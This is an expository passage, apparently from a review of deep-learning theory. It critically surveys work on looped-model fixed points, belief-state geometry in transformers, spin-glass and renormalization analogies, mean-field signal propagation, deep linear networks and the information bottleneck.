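In the models that settled, the state followed the same closed path on every loop, with a separate resting value after each layer. For a toy example, suppose layer A halves a number and layer B adds 3. Starting from 0, successive loops end at 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and approach 6. At 6, layer A gives 3 and layer B returns it to 6. The distance from 6 halves with every loop, so λ = 0.5. Studying the layers separately would miss this, because A alone would settle at 0, while B alone would keep increasing the number.

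Convergence in these models comes largely from the architecture, so it doesn't show that they have learned to keep thinking until they reach an answer. Blayney and colleagues also tested 12-layer models with random weights, and most designs converged as long as they received the original input again on every loop. Without that repeated input, none was stable. Training preserved convergence in three models converted from ordinary transformers, where the largest eigenvalue of the linear part of the update was about 0.5.

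One of the unstable random designs looked convergent when Blayney and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The state kept growing, so each loop's contribution became too small relative to the state to change its direction. Measuring the state's length as well showed that it was not converging.

Looping is also not enough if there are very few repetitions. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter model that applies each layer twice before moving on to the next. Two applications give little evidence of where a layer would eventually settle, and the model never repeats the stack as a whole.

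### Predicting the effect of an oscillation

Fixed-point analysis is more convincing when it predicts the result of an intervention. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) tested it this way on FPRM and HRM, two small looped models that solve Sudoku puzzles. They found fixed points that corresponded to correct solutions and computed the Jacobian there. The slowest mode flipped from side to side at almost every step in FPRM and spiralled slowly inwards in HRM.

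Park and Rusch proved that, near the solution, a slow mode can hold up the rest of the state. If the mode shrinks by a factor r per step and drives other parts of the state that would otherwise settle faster, those parts inherit its rate. The time they need to come within a small distance δ of the solution is then roughly

ln(1/δ) / (−ln r).

If the mode shrinks by 1% per step and everything else by 3%, the mode takes about 687 steps to fall to a thousandth of its original size. Halving it at the start shortens this by only 69 steps, because it still shrinks at the same rate. Removing it entirely leaves only the faster modes, which take about 227 steps to shrink by the same proportion.

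Park and Rusch took a state close to the solution, multiplied its slow component by 1, ½ or 0, and left the rest of the state unchanged. They then let the original network continue running. They had already predicted the response from the Jacobian and the starting state, without fitting anything to the measured response. The measured responses and the time saved closely matched the predictions in both models, and removing the component from FPRM did not change its answer. In a related analysis, factoring out the slowest mode reduced the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer applications in FPRM, and from 768 to 672 in HRM.

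The oscillation may still be useful early on. In a separate test on FPRM, Park and Rusch estimated the alternating direction from the network's recent updates, then halved that component of every later update. When they began before the answer had stabilized, final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 13.1). When they began afterwards, accuracy did not change. Removing the same amount of movement from a direction that did not oscillate lowered accuracy by 1.1 points (interval 0 to 2.8). The intervals overlap, so the evidence that early oscillation is especially important is weaker than the evidence that oscillation delays settling near the end.

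A network can also settle on a wrong answer. FPRM stops when its state has nearly stopped changing, and 8.9% of its final Sudoku answers were wrong.

### A cosine that looks like oscillation

Some claims about dynamics rest on a summary number, without any intervention. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) recorded the final-layer state h_t at each token while two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, worked through problems in law, science, code and mathematics. The displacement from one token to the next is v_t = h_(t+1) − h_t. Anderson defines coherence as the average cosine between successive displacements, v_t and v_(t+1). It is 1 if the state moves in a straight line and −1 if each step exactly reverses the direction of the previous one.

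Coherence was between −0.40 and −0.42 for both models in all four subjects. Anderson interprets this as a universal zigzag, perhaps caused by attention and feedforward layers pulling in opposite directions. This interpretation uses a baseline of 0, the value for a random walk with independent steps.

But a series of unrelated points is not a random walk. Draw three points a, b and c independently from the same distribution, and measure them from its mean. Let s² be their average squared distance from the mean. The displacements are b − a and c − b, and on average

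(b − a) · (c − b) = −s²,

because every product of two different points averages to zero, leaving only −b · b. Each displacement has an average squared length of 2s². The cosine is therefore about −s²/2s² = −0.5. The two displacements share the point b, so if b happens to lie far out in some direction, the state moves outwards to reach it and usually comes back afterwards.

This approximation works well in many dimensions, where the distances between random points are often nearly equal. In one dimension, the average is −1/3, because the second of three random numbers is the highest or lowest two times out of three. A series that doesn't oscillate can also give −0.4 if neighbouring states are slightly alike. If the correlation is 0.2 between neighbouring states and 0.04 between states two tokens apart, the expected cosine is (0.4 − 1 − 0.04)/1.6 = −0.4.

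Anderson's methods and results include no baseline from shuffled or independent states. Shuffling the order of the states within each response and recomputing the cosine would provide one. If the states really zigzagged, the true order should give a clearly more negative value than the shuffled orders. Coherence hardly varied between subjects or models, but this does not support the claim, because unrelated points would also give much the same value everywhere. The measure also compares the finished output at different tokens, so it does not show how attention and feedforward layers affect each other within a token. The "universal oscillation" may well be an artifact of subtracting neighbouring points.

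### A shape predicted in advance

*Computational mechanics*, which physicists developed to study how far chaotic systems can be predicted, led to a more specific prediction about transformers. It starts with a hidden Markov model, a source that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can do no better than maintain a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is called a belief state.

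If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after token x the new one is

η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) 1).

T^(x) contains the probability of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Consider a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit in that order. At first, the next token is equally likely to be any of the three. Suppose the observer sees a 1. It was either the fixed 1, with weight 1/3, or a random bit that came out as 1, with weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. So the probability is 2/3 that the random bit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the next token is also a 1, only the random bit could have produced it, so the fixed 0 must follow.

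Two different belief states can lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Before seeing any tokens, the observer gives 0 and 1 equal chances. After seeing a 0 and then a 1, the observer knows that the random bit comes next, so it again gives 0 and 1 equal chances.

When a source has three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. For a source called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a transformer trained to predict the source's tokens should represent this fractal. To test this, they trained a small transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to map its 64-dimensional residual stream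 onto the belief states. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal.

A flexible regression could impose a shape on unrelated data, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared in the 80% of the data that they held out from the regression. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which kept the fractal target but broke its connection to the activations, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

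Linear regression on Mess3 cannot distinguish a belief state from an accurate prediction of the next token, because the next-token probabilities in this source are a reversible linear function of the belief state. A second source, RRXOR, is a better test because several of its 36 belief states share the same next-token prediction. It emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). This geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers.

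The representation did not have to be linear either. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. They also cite work that found belief-state geometry in recurrent networks.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examined how a transformer builds the fractal. In a network trained on Mess3, the activations after attention but before the feedforward part of the layer formed a different fractal. Attention had added up one vector for each earlier token, with less weight on more distant ones. The final layer's output matched the predicted belief states. So the geometry describes well what the network ends up representing, but the network does not compute it with the observer's step-by-step formula.

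Belief states could fit into a model of realistic size if the model tracks independent sources separately. Five independent sources with three hidden states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, and a full distribution over them needs 242 dimensions. Five separate distributions need only two dimensions each, or ten in all. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that small transformers separate the sources, using a different set of directions for each, with the sets nearly perpendicular to one another.

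### Whether networks use their belief states

Shai and colleagues had shown that belief states could be read from a network, but had not tested whether changing them would change its predictions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) returned to their Mess3 network to test this. Mess3 suits this test because researchers can calculate exactly what the network should predict for any belief state they insert. The paper argues that probes without regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights, tend to favour directions that do not have the expected effect when researchers intervene on them. Shai and colleagues had used ordinary regression, which has no such penalty, so an excellent fit is weak evidence that the network uses the directions the regression found.

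The same gap can appear in language models that were trained on ordinary text and are given sequences from a hidden Markov model only in their prompt. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that a probe could read the belief state accurately from OLMo-2-1B, but even replacing the entire residual stream at the chosen point had none of the expected effect. The interventions did work in other models, and worked best in those that predicted most accurately. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) likewise found that belief states were readable and affected the output in several open models that predicted the sequences almost as well as possible.

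Causal tests have since become more common in this line of work. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained transformers on the joint record of two interacting processes. Part of its hypothesis was that belief states affect the transformers' predictions, and it tested this by patching in different belief states. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) is a benchmark for claims about the states that transformers represent. It combines interventions with an untrained transformer as a baseline.

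### The search in natural language

Nobody knows the hidden states behind natural language, if it has a manageable set of them. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got around this by adding a known hidden variable to generated text. While a language model wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea nudged its activations at every token along one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in an imaginary ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with 95% probability and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone.

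A linear probe recovered the ideal observer's belief state from this transformer with an R² of 0.49. But a probe on a control transformer, whose training text could jump from any of the eight directions to any other, reached 0.41. Most of the score therefore came from identifying the current direction from the words, and only about 0.08 came from learning the order of the ring. Before the first switch in each document, where the order doesn't help, the two transformers scored the same.

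Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each of the eight directions and plotted the averages on two principal components. The averages formed a ring in the correct order, but the ring disappeared when Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch. Just after a switch, the activations may still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour on the ring. Those traces would pull neighbouring averages together and could produce a ring even if the transformer had not learned one.

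A direct search then found a fainter ring in other dimensions. Jerpelea fitted a circle to the averages in each of the 2,520 possible orders, and the true order fitted best. In both control transformers, the true order ranked near the middle. The first ring was at least partly an artifact, but the second was real and accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, an existing language model, without planting any there first. Levinson looked for groups of features that together fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. That shape is not enough to show a belief state, since several features could each cover one part of the triangle without representing any mixture of possibilities. Levinson therefore tested whether a position in the triangle predicted the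 next token better than the best single feature did. Five of 13 candidate groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

Levinson also pushed the model's activations towards particular corners and checked whether the text changed as expected. The random groups had steering scores between 0.15 and 0.36, which overlapped with those of most real candidates. Only one candidate had both a prediction advantage and a steering score higher than any random group's, at 0.42. It seemed to distinguish first-, second- and third-person text. But it predicted the next token better than the best single feature only near the corners. In the middle of the triangle, where a mixture should matter most, the single feature did better.

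## Statistical physics of large networks, from 2014

Physicists developed statistical physics for systems with too many parts to follow one by one. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet a short formula, the ideal gas law, gives its pressure because the individual collisions average out. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that physicists derive this law for infinitely many molecules, but it also describes finite amounts of gas accurately. Simple formulas might also describe average behaviour in a network with millions of weights.

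Physicists had used models of disordered magnets since the 1980s to analyse associative memories, networks that recover a stored pattern from a damaged copy. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) traces the present field back to that work, though it focuses on deep networks trained by gradient descent.

### The loss surface as a spin glass

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures the network's error. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights. Small networks often got stuck in valleys where the loss was still high, but researchers who trained large networks from different starting points kept reaching about the same loss. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) proposed an explanation based on the spin glass, a model of a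 magnet whose atoms pull on one another in random, conflicting directions.

Apart from a constant factor, the output of a ReLU network is a sum over every path from an input to the output:

Y = sum over paths of (input value) × (1 if the path is active, 0 if not) × (product of the weights on the path).

The energy of a spin glass is also a sum of products, each multiplied by its own random number. Choromanska and colleagues needed several assumptions to turn the network's sum into this one.

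| Assumption | In a real network |
|---|---|
| Every path has its own independent, normally distributed input | All paths from the same pixel carry the same value |
| Every path is equally likely to be active, whatever the input | The input and the weights decide which units are active, and paths share units |
| A much smaller set of distinct weights would do almost as well | Often roughly true of large networks |
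| Every product of those distinct weights appears about equally often | Two weights from the same layer never lie on the same path |
| The average squared weight is fixed | Ordinary training lets it change |

The first assumption, that each path has its own independent input, is far from true. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 25 units and one output has 100 × 25 × 25 = 62,500 paths. The spin glass model assigns each path an independent random number, but the network has only 100 input values, each shared by 625 paths. Choromanska and colleagues called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and explained that no existing theory could handle the dependencies.

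Mathematicians had already proved that in a large spin glass, almost all local minima lie in a narrow band just above the lowest possible energy. At higher energies, nearly every flat spot is a saddle point with many downhill directions. If neural networks were similar, training a large one would rarely end in a local minimum much worse than the best one.

To check this, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on shrunken images of handwritten digits, using one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units. The final losses varied less in larger networks, as they did in simulated spin glasses. But this is weak support for the theory. With one hidden layer, each path has only two weights, so the corresponding spin glass multiplies its variables in pairs. Such a spin glass has only two local minima, which are mirror images with equal energy, so it has no band of many minima to compare with the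 networks' results.

The theory also implies that the barriers between minima grow with the size of the network. But Huang and Deng describe later work that found paths of almost constant low loss between the solutions of separate training runs. A proof shows that all the lowest points belong to one connected region in sufficiently large networks with ReLU-like units. Huang and Deng also say that nobody has verified the independence and redundancy assumptions for practical architectures.

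*The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) extended the calculation beyond ReLU units but described the original assumptions as "very strong". According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has given up deriving explicit links between neural networks and spin glasses, and treats spin glasses as convenient test cases for gradient descent. The observation that large networks reach similar losses came before the theory and does not depend on it. Treating the spin-glass calculation as the explanation is overconfident, because its mathematics, though correct, describes a model that differs from real networks.

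### The renormalization dispute

Renormalization describes a system at coarser and coarser scales. The usual example is the Ising model, in which spins point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. One step might replace each 2 × 2 block of spins with a single spin and work out how strongly the new spins affect each other. For a one-dimensional chain, physicists can do this exactly. Removing every other spin changes the coupling J between neighbours to J′, where

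tanh J′ = (tanh J)².

Starting from J = 1, the coupling falls to about 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11 over three steps, so distant spins in the chain hardly affect each other.

Deep networks also seem to move from fine detail to coarse features. *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) made the comparison precise for stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h. An energy function E(v, h) determines how probable each combination of their values is. Training adjusts E until the machine produces visible patterns about as often as they occur in the data. The values of the hidden units then serve as data for the next machine in the stack.

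In the version of renormalization that Mehta and Schwab used, a function T(v, h) links the original spins to the coarser ones. They set

T(v, h) = −E(v, h) + H(v),

where H(v) is the energy function that describes the data. They then proved that the hidden units have the same distribution as the coarse-grained spins.

The proof is correct, but it holds for any E, including the E of a machine with random weights. The equation therefore fails the random-network test as evidence about learning. Training matters only for a further condition, that the sum of e^T(v, h) over all h equals 1 for every v. A machine meets this condition if it reproduces the data exactly.

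Mehta and Schwab also trained a stack on 40 × 40 Ising grids. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact patch of spins, and the patches grew from layer to layer, as in block renormalization. They did not build this locality into the network, but they did add a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Because nearby spins in an Ising grid are the most strongly correlated, a network limited to a few connections should use them on neighbouring spins whether or not it is renormalizing.

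Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected that renormalization can preserve a system's free energy and still get the probabilities of its original states wrong. The free energy depends only on the sum of the states' statistical weights. Weights of 1 and 1 have the same sum as weights of 1.8 and 0.2, but they give probabilities of 50% and 50% instead of 90% and 10%.

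In *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied that they had never relied on free energy alone. Their mapping uses the stricter condition on the sum of e^T(v, h), which the counterexample violates. They acknowledged that a misprint in their original paper had presented the two conditions as equivalent.

The reply rebuts the counterexample, but Lin and colleagues responded in a revised version that the stricter condition isn't enough either. Any two systems that do not interact satisfy it, so a cat could count as a renormalized dog. Their objection still stands that physicists begin renormalization by choosing what to preserve, such as the overall magnetization, whereas a network trained on unlabelled data has no specified quantities to preserve.

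Later experiments counted against the simple analogy. Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, trained a Boltzmann machine on Ising grids at many temperatures and passed patterns through it repeatedly. The patterns moved towards the critical temperature, while ordinary renormalization moves them away from it. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) reports the same difference. The machine's patterns reproduced one of the Ising model's known scaling properties, but a test of stacked machines cast doubt on whether each layer performs one step of renormalization.

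### Mean-field theory of signals

Fixed-point analysis fails for ordinary deep networks because each layer has different weights. Mean-field theory avoids this problem for untrained networks, where the weights of every layer come from the same random distribution. In a wide layer, the differences between individual weights average out, so one equation can describe all the layers.

Suppose that each layer has N units and that unit i receives

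z_i = (sum over j of W_ij φ(z_j)) + b_i,

where the z_j on the right belong to the previous layer and φ is the activation function, such as ReLU. The weights W have mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, and the biases b have mean 0 and variance σ_b². Let q be the average of z² over a layer. When we square the sum, the products of different weights average to zero. That leaves N terms, each contributing σ_w²/N times the average of φ(z)², so

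q_new = σ_w² × (average of φ(z)²) + σ_b².

Because each z is a sum of many independent terms, its distribution approaches a bell curve with variance q as N grows. The average on the right then depends only on q, and applying the equation repeatedly gives the size of the signal at any depth. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) derived this recursion and a similar one for the correlation between two inputs. Both recursions closely matched simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer.

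A useful network must also keep different inputs apart. Each layer multiplies the squared length of a small difference between two inputs by

χ = σ_w² × (average of φ′(z)²),

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If χ is below 1, all inputs gradually become indistinguishable. If it is above 1, even tiny differences grow. The critical point between the two, χ = 1, is called the edge of chaos. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that the same factor governs the gradients that training sends backwards, which vanish when χ is below 1 and explode when it is above 1.

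The calculation is especially simple for ReLU units. Only the positive half of the bell curve gets through, so the average of φ(z)² is q/2 and the average of φ′(z)² is 1/2. Without biases,

q_new = (σ_w²/2) q and χ = σ_w²/2.

Each layer multiplies the squared signal by half the weight variance σ_w², so the critical value of σ_w² is 2. With σ_w² = 1.8, the factor is 0.9, and 50 layers reduce the squared signal to about 0.5% of its original value (about 7% in length). With σ_w² = 2.2, the factor is 1.1, and 50 layers multiply the squared signal by about 117 (about 11 in length). Over 10,000 layers, even a factor of 0.999 leaves less than 0.005% of the squared signal.

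Schoenholz and colleagues worked with bounded activation functions, for which q settles at a fixed value. When χ is below 1, the difference between two inputs then fades over a typical depth of

ξ = 1 / |ln χ|.

This is the formula for a recurrent network's memory span, with layers in place of tokens, so χ = 0.9 gives a ξ of about 9.5 layers. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and found that training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, or 57 layers in this example. They had no explanation for the number 6. The predicted boundary held for both datasets, two training algorithms and several lengths of training.

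The theory also made correct predictions about dropout, which randomly silences some units during training. Even two copies of the same input drift apart when different units are silenced for each, so no exact critical point remains. In the experiments, silencing 1% of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

In 2018, a team that included Jeffrey Pennington extended the theory to convolutional networks. Their paper (cited in *The edge of chaos*, 2021) describes how to train convolutional networks with 10,000 layers without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, or normalization layers, which rescale the signal. Very deep networks usually need at least one of these.

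Mean-field signal propagation has held up because its formula predicted which networks would train, and experiments confirmed the predictions. It does not predict how well the trained networks will perform. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks that learned their training images perfectly but classified only 55% of new CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

Researchers are still refining the theory. *Dropout Universality* (2026) develops its treatment of dropout, and *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) corrects for the limited width of real networks. In a finite layer, the growth factor fluctuates. Factors of 1.1 and 0.9 average 1, but applying both multiplies a signal by 0.99. Keeping the typical signal steady therefore requires a slightly larger weight variance than the infinite-width formula gives. The difference is inversely proportional to the layer's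 width. According to the paper, the edge of chaos also moves to a larger variance, a point on which earlier work disagreed.

### Two infinite limits and the transfer of settings

Extending the theory from random networks to training raised a new problem, because there is more than one way to make a network infinitely wide. Suppose the output is the sum of N units' activations multiplied by a scale factor s, and training must change the output by 1. If all the units change equally, each must change by 1/(sN). With s = 1/√N, this change is 0.01 when N = 10,000 and approaches zero as N grows. With s = 1/N, each unit must change by 1 at any width.

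Researchers distinguish two training regimes, lazy and rich. In the lazy limit, the network's internal features barely change from their random initialization, although its output changes a lot. Training then reduces to a form of linear regression that theorists can solve exactly. In the rich limit, the units learn new features.

Real networks of modest size show the same contrast. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 ReLU units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and turned towards the directions used by the three units. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved. The lazy theory is exact in its limit, but it leaves out how weights turn towards useful directions, which is an important part of deep learning.

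The rich limit has a practical use. Developers must choose hyperparameters, such as the size of each training step, before training. The best values can change with the size of the model, and trying many values on a large model takes a lot of computation. The *maximal update parametrization*, or μP, is a set of rules for rescaling these settings so that training changes features by a similar amount in networks of different widths. Developers can then find good settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one.

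Simon and colleagues cite this transfer as one way theory already helps practitioners. The theory is less settled for depth. To keep the residual stream from growing without bound, theorists can divide each layer's contribution by the number of layers or by the square root of that number. Transformers trained under the two rules reach qualitatively different solutions, and it isn't clear which rule's limit matters more. Large models may also have more attention heads, longer contexts or more "experts" (alternative blocks within a layer), and each of these has its own mathematical limits.

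### Deep linear networks

Another approach is to simplify the network until its training can be solved exactly. A deep linear network has no activation functions, so it just multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another:

f(x) = W_L … W_2 W_1 x.

The whole product is equivalent to a single matrix, so depth doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it changes how the network learns because the weights multiply each other. In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, with suitable inputs and starting weights, training splits into separate modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the desired outputs, and has a strength s that depends on the data.

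For a network with two layers, let a and b be the weights for one mode in the first and second layers, and let u = ab be the strength learned so far. Gradient descent on the error ½(s − ab)² changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If a and b start out equal, then

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Progress is slow at first because u is small, then speeds up, and slows again as u approaches s. The time needed to reach half of s from a small starting value u₀ is

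t = ln((s − u₀)/u₀) / 2s.

If both modes start at u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at t = 1.04 and a mode of strength 1 at t = 3.45. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached less than 1% of its final strength. A network with a single layer would follow du/dt = s − u and learn both at the same relative pace, so depth is the reason the strong mode is learned first.

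Simon and colleagues connect this result to nonlinear networks, which often learn simple functions before complex ones. Wide networks in the rich regime also tend to learn a task piece by piece when their initial weights are very small. Abrupt transitions during training and strong effects of the starting weights appear in both linear and nonlinear networks. These similarities are qualitative, and the exact learning times apply only under the solution's special conditions.

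Other results carry over less well. As Huang and Deng note, the proof that deep linear networks have no bad local minima covers squared error but not cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. Networks with more than three layers can also have saddle points so flat that gradient descent may not leave them easily.

### The case for learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that work of this kind is growing into a scientific theory of deep learning, which they propose to call *learning mechanics*. They point to five kinds of progress: solvable models, informative limits, simple empirical laws, theories of hyperparameters, and behaviour that recurs across different networks. One of the empirical laws is the regular improvement in performance as models, data and computing power grow. They want the theory to make quantitative predictions that experiments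 can check, with explicit bounds on where it applies.

Sceptics doubt that a fundamental theory is possible, or that it would matter. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers have full access to a network's insides and to the equations of its training, and that the main obstacle is complexity. This answers the worry that networks are opaque, but not the harder problem of data. Mean-field theory could ignore the data because it dealt with random networks, but what a trained network learns depends on the data, and Simon and colleagues concede that no one has yet found a simple description of real datasets. They also acknowledge that each solvable nonlinear model captures only part of learning, that the models share no common framework, and that theory still plays little role in everyday practice.

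They argue partly by analogy with physics, for example by comparing deep linear networks to the hydrogen atom. The renormalization dispute is a reason to give such analogies little weight until they yield predictions. Some standard physics may not apply to networks at all. Huang and Deng point out that the random noise in training varies with the weights and the data, so a network need not reach the kind of equilibrium that many standard formulas assume.

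### What the theories reveal about one network

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. Their theory mainly describes averages, and in the infinite-width limit it leaves out, by design, what any one unit does. Two networks trained from different random weights can both match the theory's predictions even if the unit that responds to dogs in one responds to cars in the other. The local learning coefficient, a later import, differs because researchers estimate it for a particular trained solution.

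Theories of averages can still help someone studying a single network. Mean-field theory predicts how similar two inputs should look after many random layers. If χ is below 1, images of a cat and a dog will produce almost identical activations deep in an untrained network, so their similarity there is not evidence of a learned concept of "animal". If training was lazy rather than rich, the hidden units are still close to their random starting values, and a detailed description of what each one detects would mostly describe the initialization.

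The exact theory of deep linear networks predicts which modes a network will have learned at any moment, and therefore what the network computes, but not how its hidden units respond. For any invertible matrix M, the layers M W_1 and W_2 M⁻¹ compute the same function as W_1 and W_2, although their hidden units respond differently. Researchers still have to look at a particular network's weights to find out what its hidden units do.

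## Information planes and principal components, from 2015

Researchers have used information theory and principal component analysis to follow networks through training. Information theory can describe a whole layer at once, because mixing the layer's units with an invertible matrix doesn't change how much information they carry about the input. Principal component analysis reduces thousands of numbers to a curve on a page. The measurements created much of the order that appeared in the resulting plots, which suggested that training happens in stages.

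### Fitting, then compression

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 4,096 equally likely inputs has 12, because 2¹² = 4,096. The mutual information between an input X and a layer's activations T is the amount by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

H(X|T) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows T. If T narrows 4,096 equally likely inputs to 64, 6 of the original 12 bits of uncertainty remain, so T carries 6 bits of information about X.

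In 1999, Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck, a trade-off between keeping useful information and discarding the rest. The best representation T of an input X with label Y minimizes

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where a larger β puts more weight on predicting the label. Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that the layers of a deep network approach this optimum. They proposed following each layer on the *information plane*, a plot with I(X;T) on one axis and I(T;Y) on the other.

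*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) did this for small networks of tanh units. Tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and a unit is saturated when its output is close to either end. The 4,096 possible inputs fell into 64 groups, and the label depended only on the group. An ideal layer could therefore discard everything about an input except its group, keeping at most 6 of the 12 bits that identify the input.

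On average over 50 training runs, the layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this *compression phase* to the randomness of training, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Once the error is small, the random part of the gradient dominates. They argued that the resulting random changes to the weights erase detail irrelevant to the label. They believed that compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit. They also concluded that so many different networks do equally well that interpreting single units can be meaningless.

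When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, however, the compression phase also removed information about the label.

### How bins produce a finite number

An ordinary network adds no noise, so the input determines its activations exactly. If the inputs vary continuously, I(X;T) is generally infinite. If the inputs form a finite set, a tanh layer almost always gives each one different activations, even if the differences are tiny, so I(X;T) equals H(X). For the 4,096 inputs in the 2017 experiment, the true value therefore stayed at 12 bits in every tanh layer throughout training.

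Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had discussed this weakness and suggested adding noise to fix it, but the networks they measured had no noise. They divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and treated all outputs in the same bin as identical, which gave them a number that changed.

Consider a single tanh unit with weight w and four equally likely inputs: −2, −1, 1 and 2. Its four outputs always differ, so the true information is always 2 bits. The binned information depends on the width of the bins, which here start at −1:

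| Weight w | Outputs | Bins 1 wide | Bins 0.5 wide | Bins 0.01 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.100, ±0.197 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 0.5 | ±0.462, ±0.762 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | ±0.964, ±0.999 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Weights often grow during training. With bins 0.5 wide, the information rises from 1 bit to 2 and then falls back to 1, as in fitting followed by compression. The outputs start bunched on either side of zero and end bunched near −1 and 1, and in both cases they occupy only two of these medium-sized bins. With the other two widths, the information does not change.

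A ReLU unit outputs 0 for both negative inputs, and w and 2w for the positive ones. With bins 0.5 wide, its information rises from 0 to 1.5 bits as w grows, then stays there because larger weights only move the outputs farther apart.

### Compression without its cause or its benefit

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues made the same calculation for one unit with normally distributed inputs and 30 bins. As the weight grew, the information rose and then fell towards 1 bit for tanh, but only rose for ReLU. They also reproduced the 2017 result with the original code. When they replaced the tanh units with ReLU units, the compression phase disappeared from those layers. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using an estimator that assumes a little noise instead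 of using bins.

Compression did not require randomness in training. Tanh networks compressed similarly when every update used the whole training set instead of a random batch. Compression was also not tied to good performance on new data. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the inputs compressed while they overfitted. Deep linear networks did not compress, yet some generalized well and others badly.

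Networks can still discard irrelevant information. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones. Its information about the useless inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the useful ones grew. The fall happened during fitting, not in a later phase, and the total information about the input did not compress.

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues worked out what the binned number had been measuring. They added noise to every hidden unit as part of the network's normal operation, which makes the mutual information finite. The noise blurs nearby activations together, so the mutual information depends on how far apart the network places its inputs. A small amount of noise had little effect on a digit classifier's accuracy.

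In a noisy version of the 2017 network, information about the input fell when the activations for inputs of the same class formed tight clusters. The binned estimate of that information tracked the same clustering, even in networks without noise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had therefore detected a real change in how the activations were arranged during training, not a loss of information.

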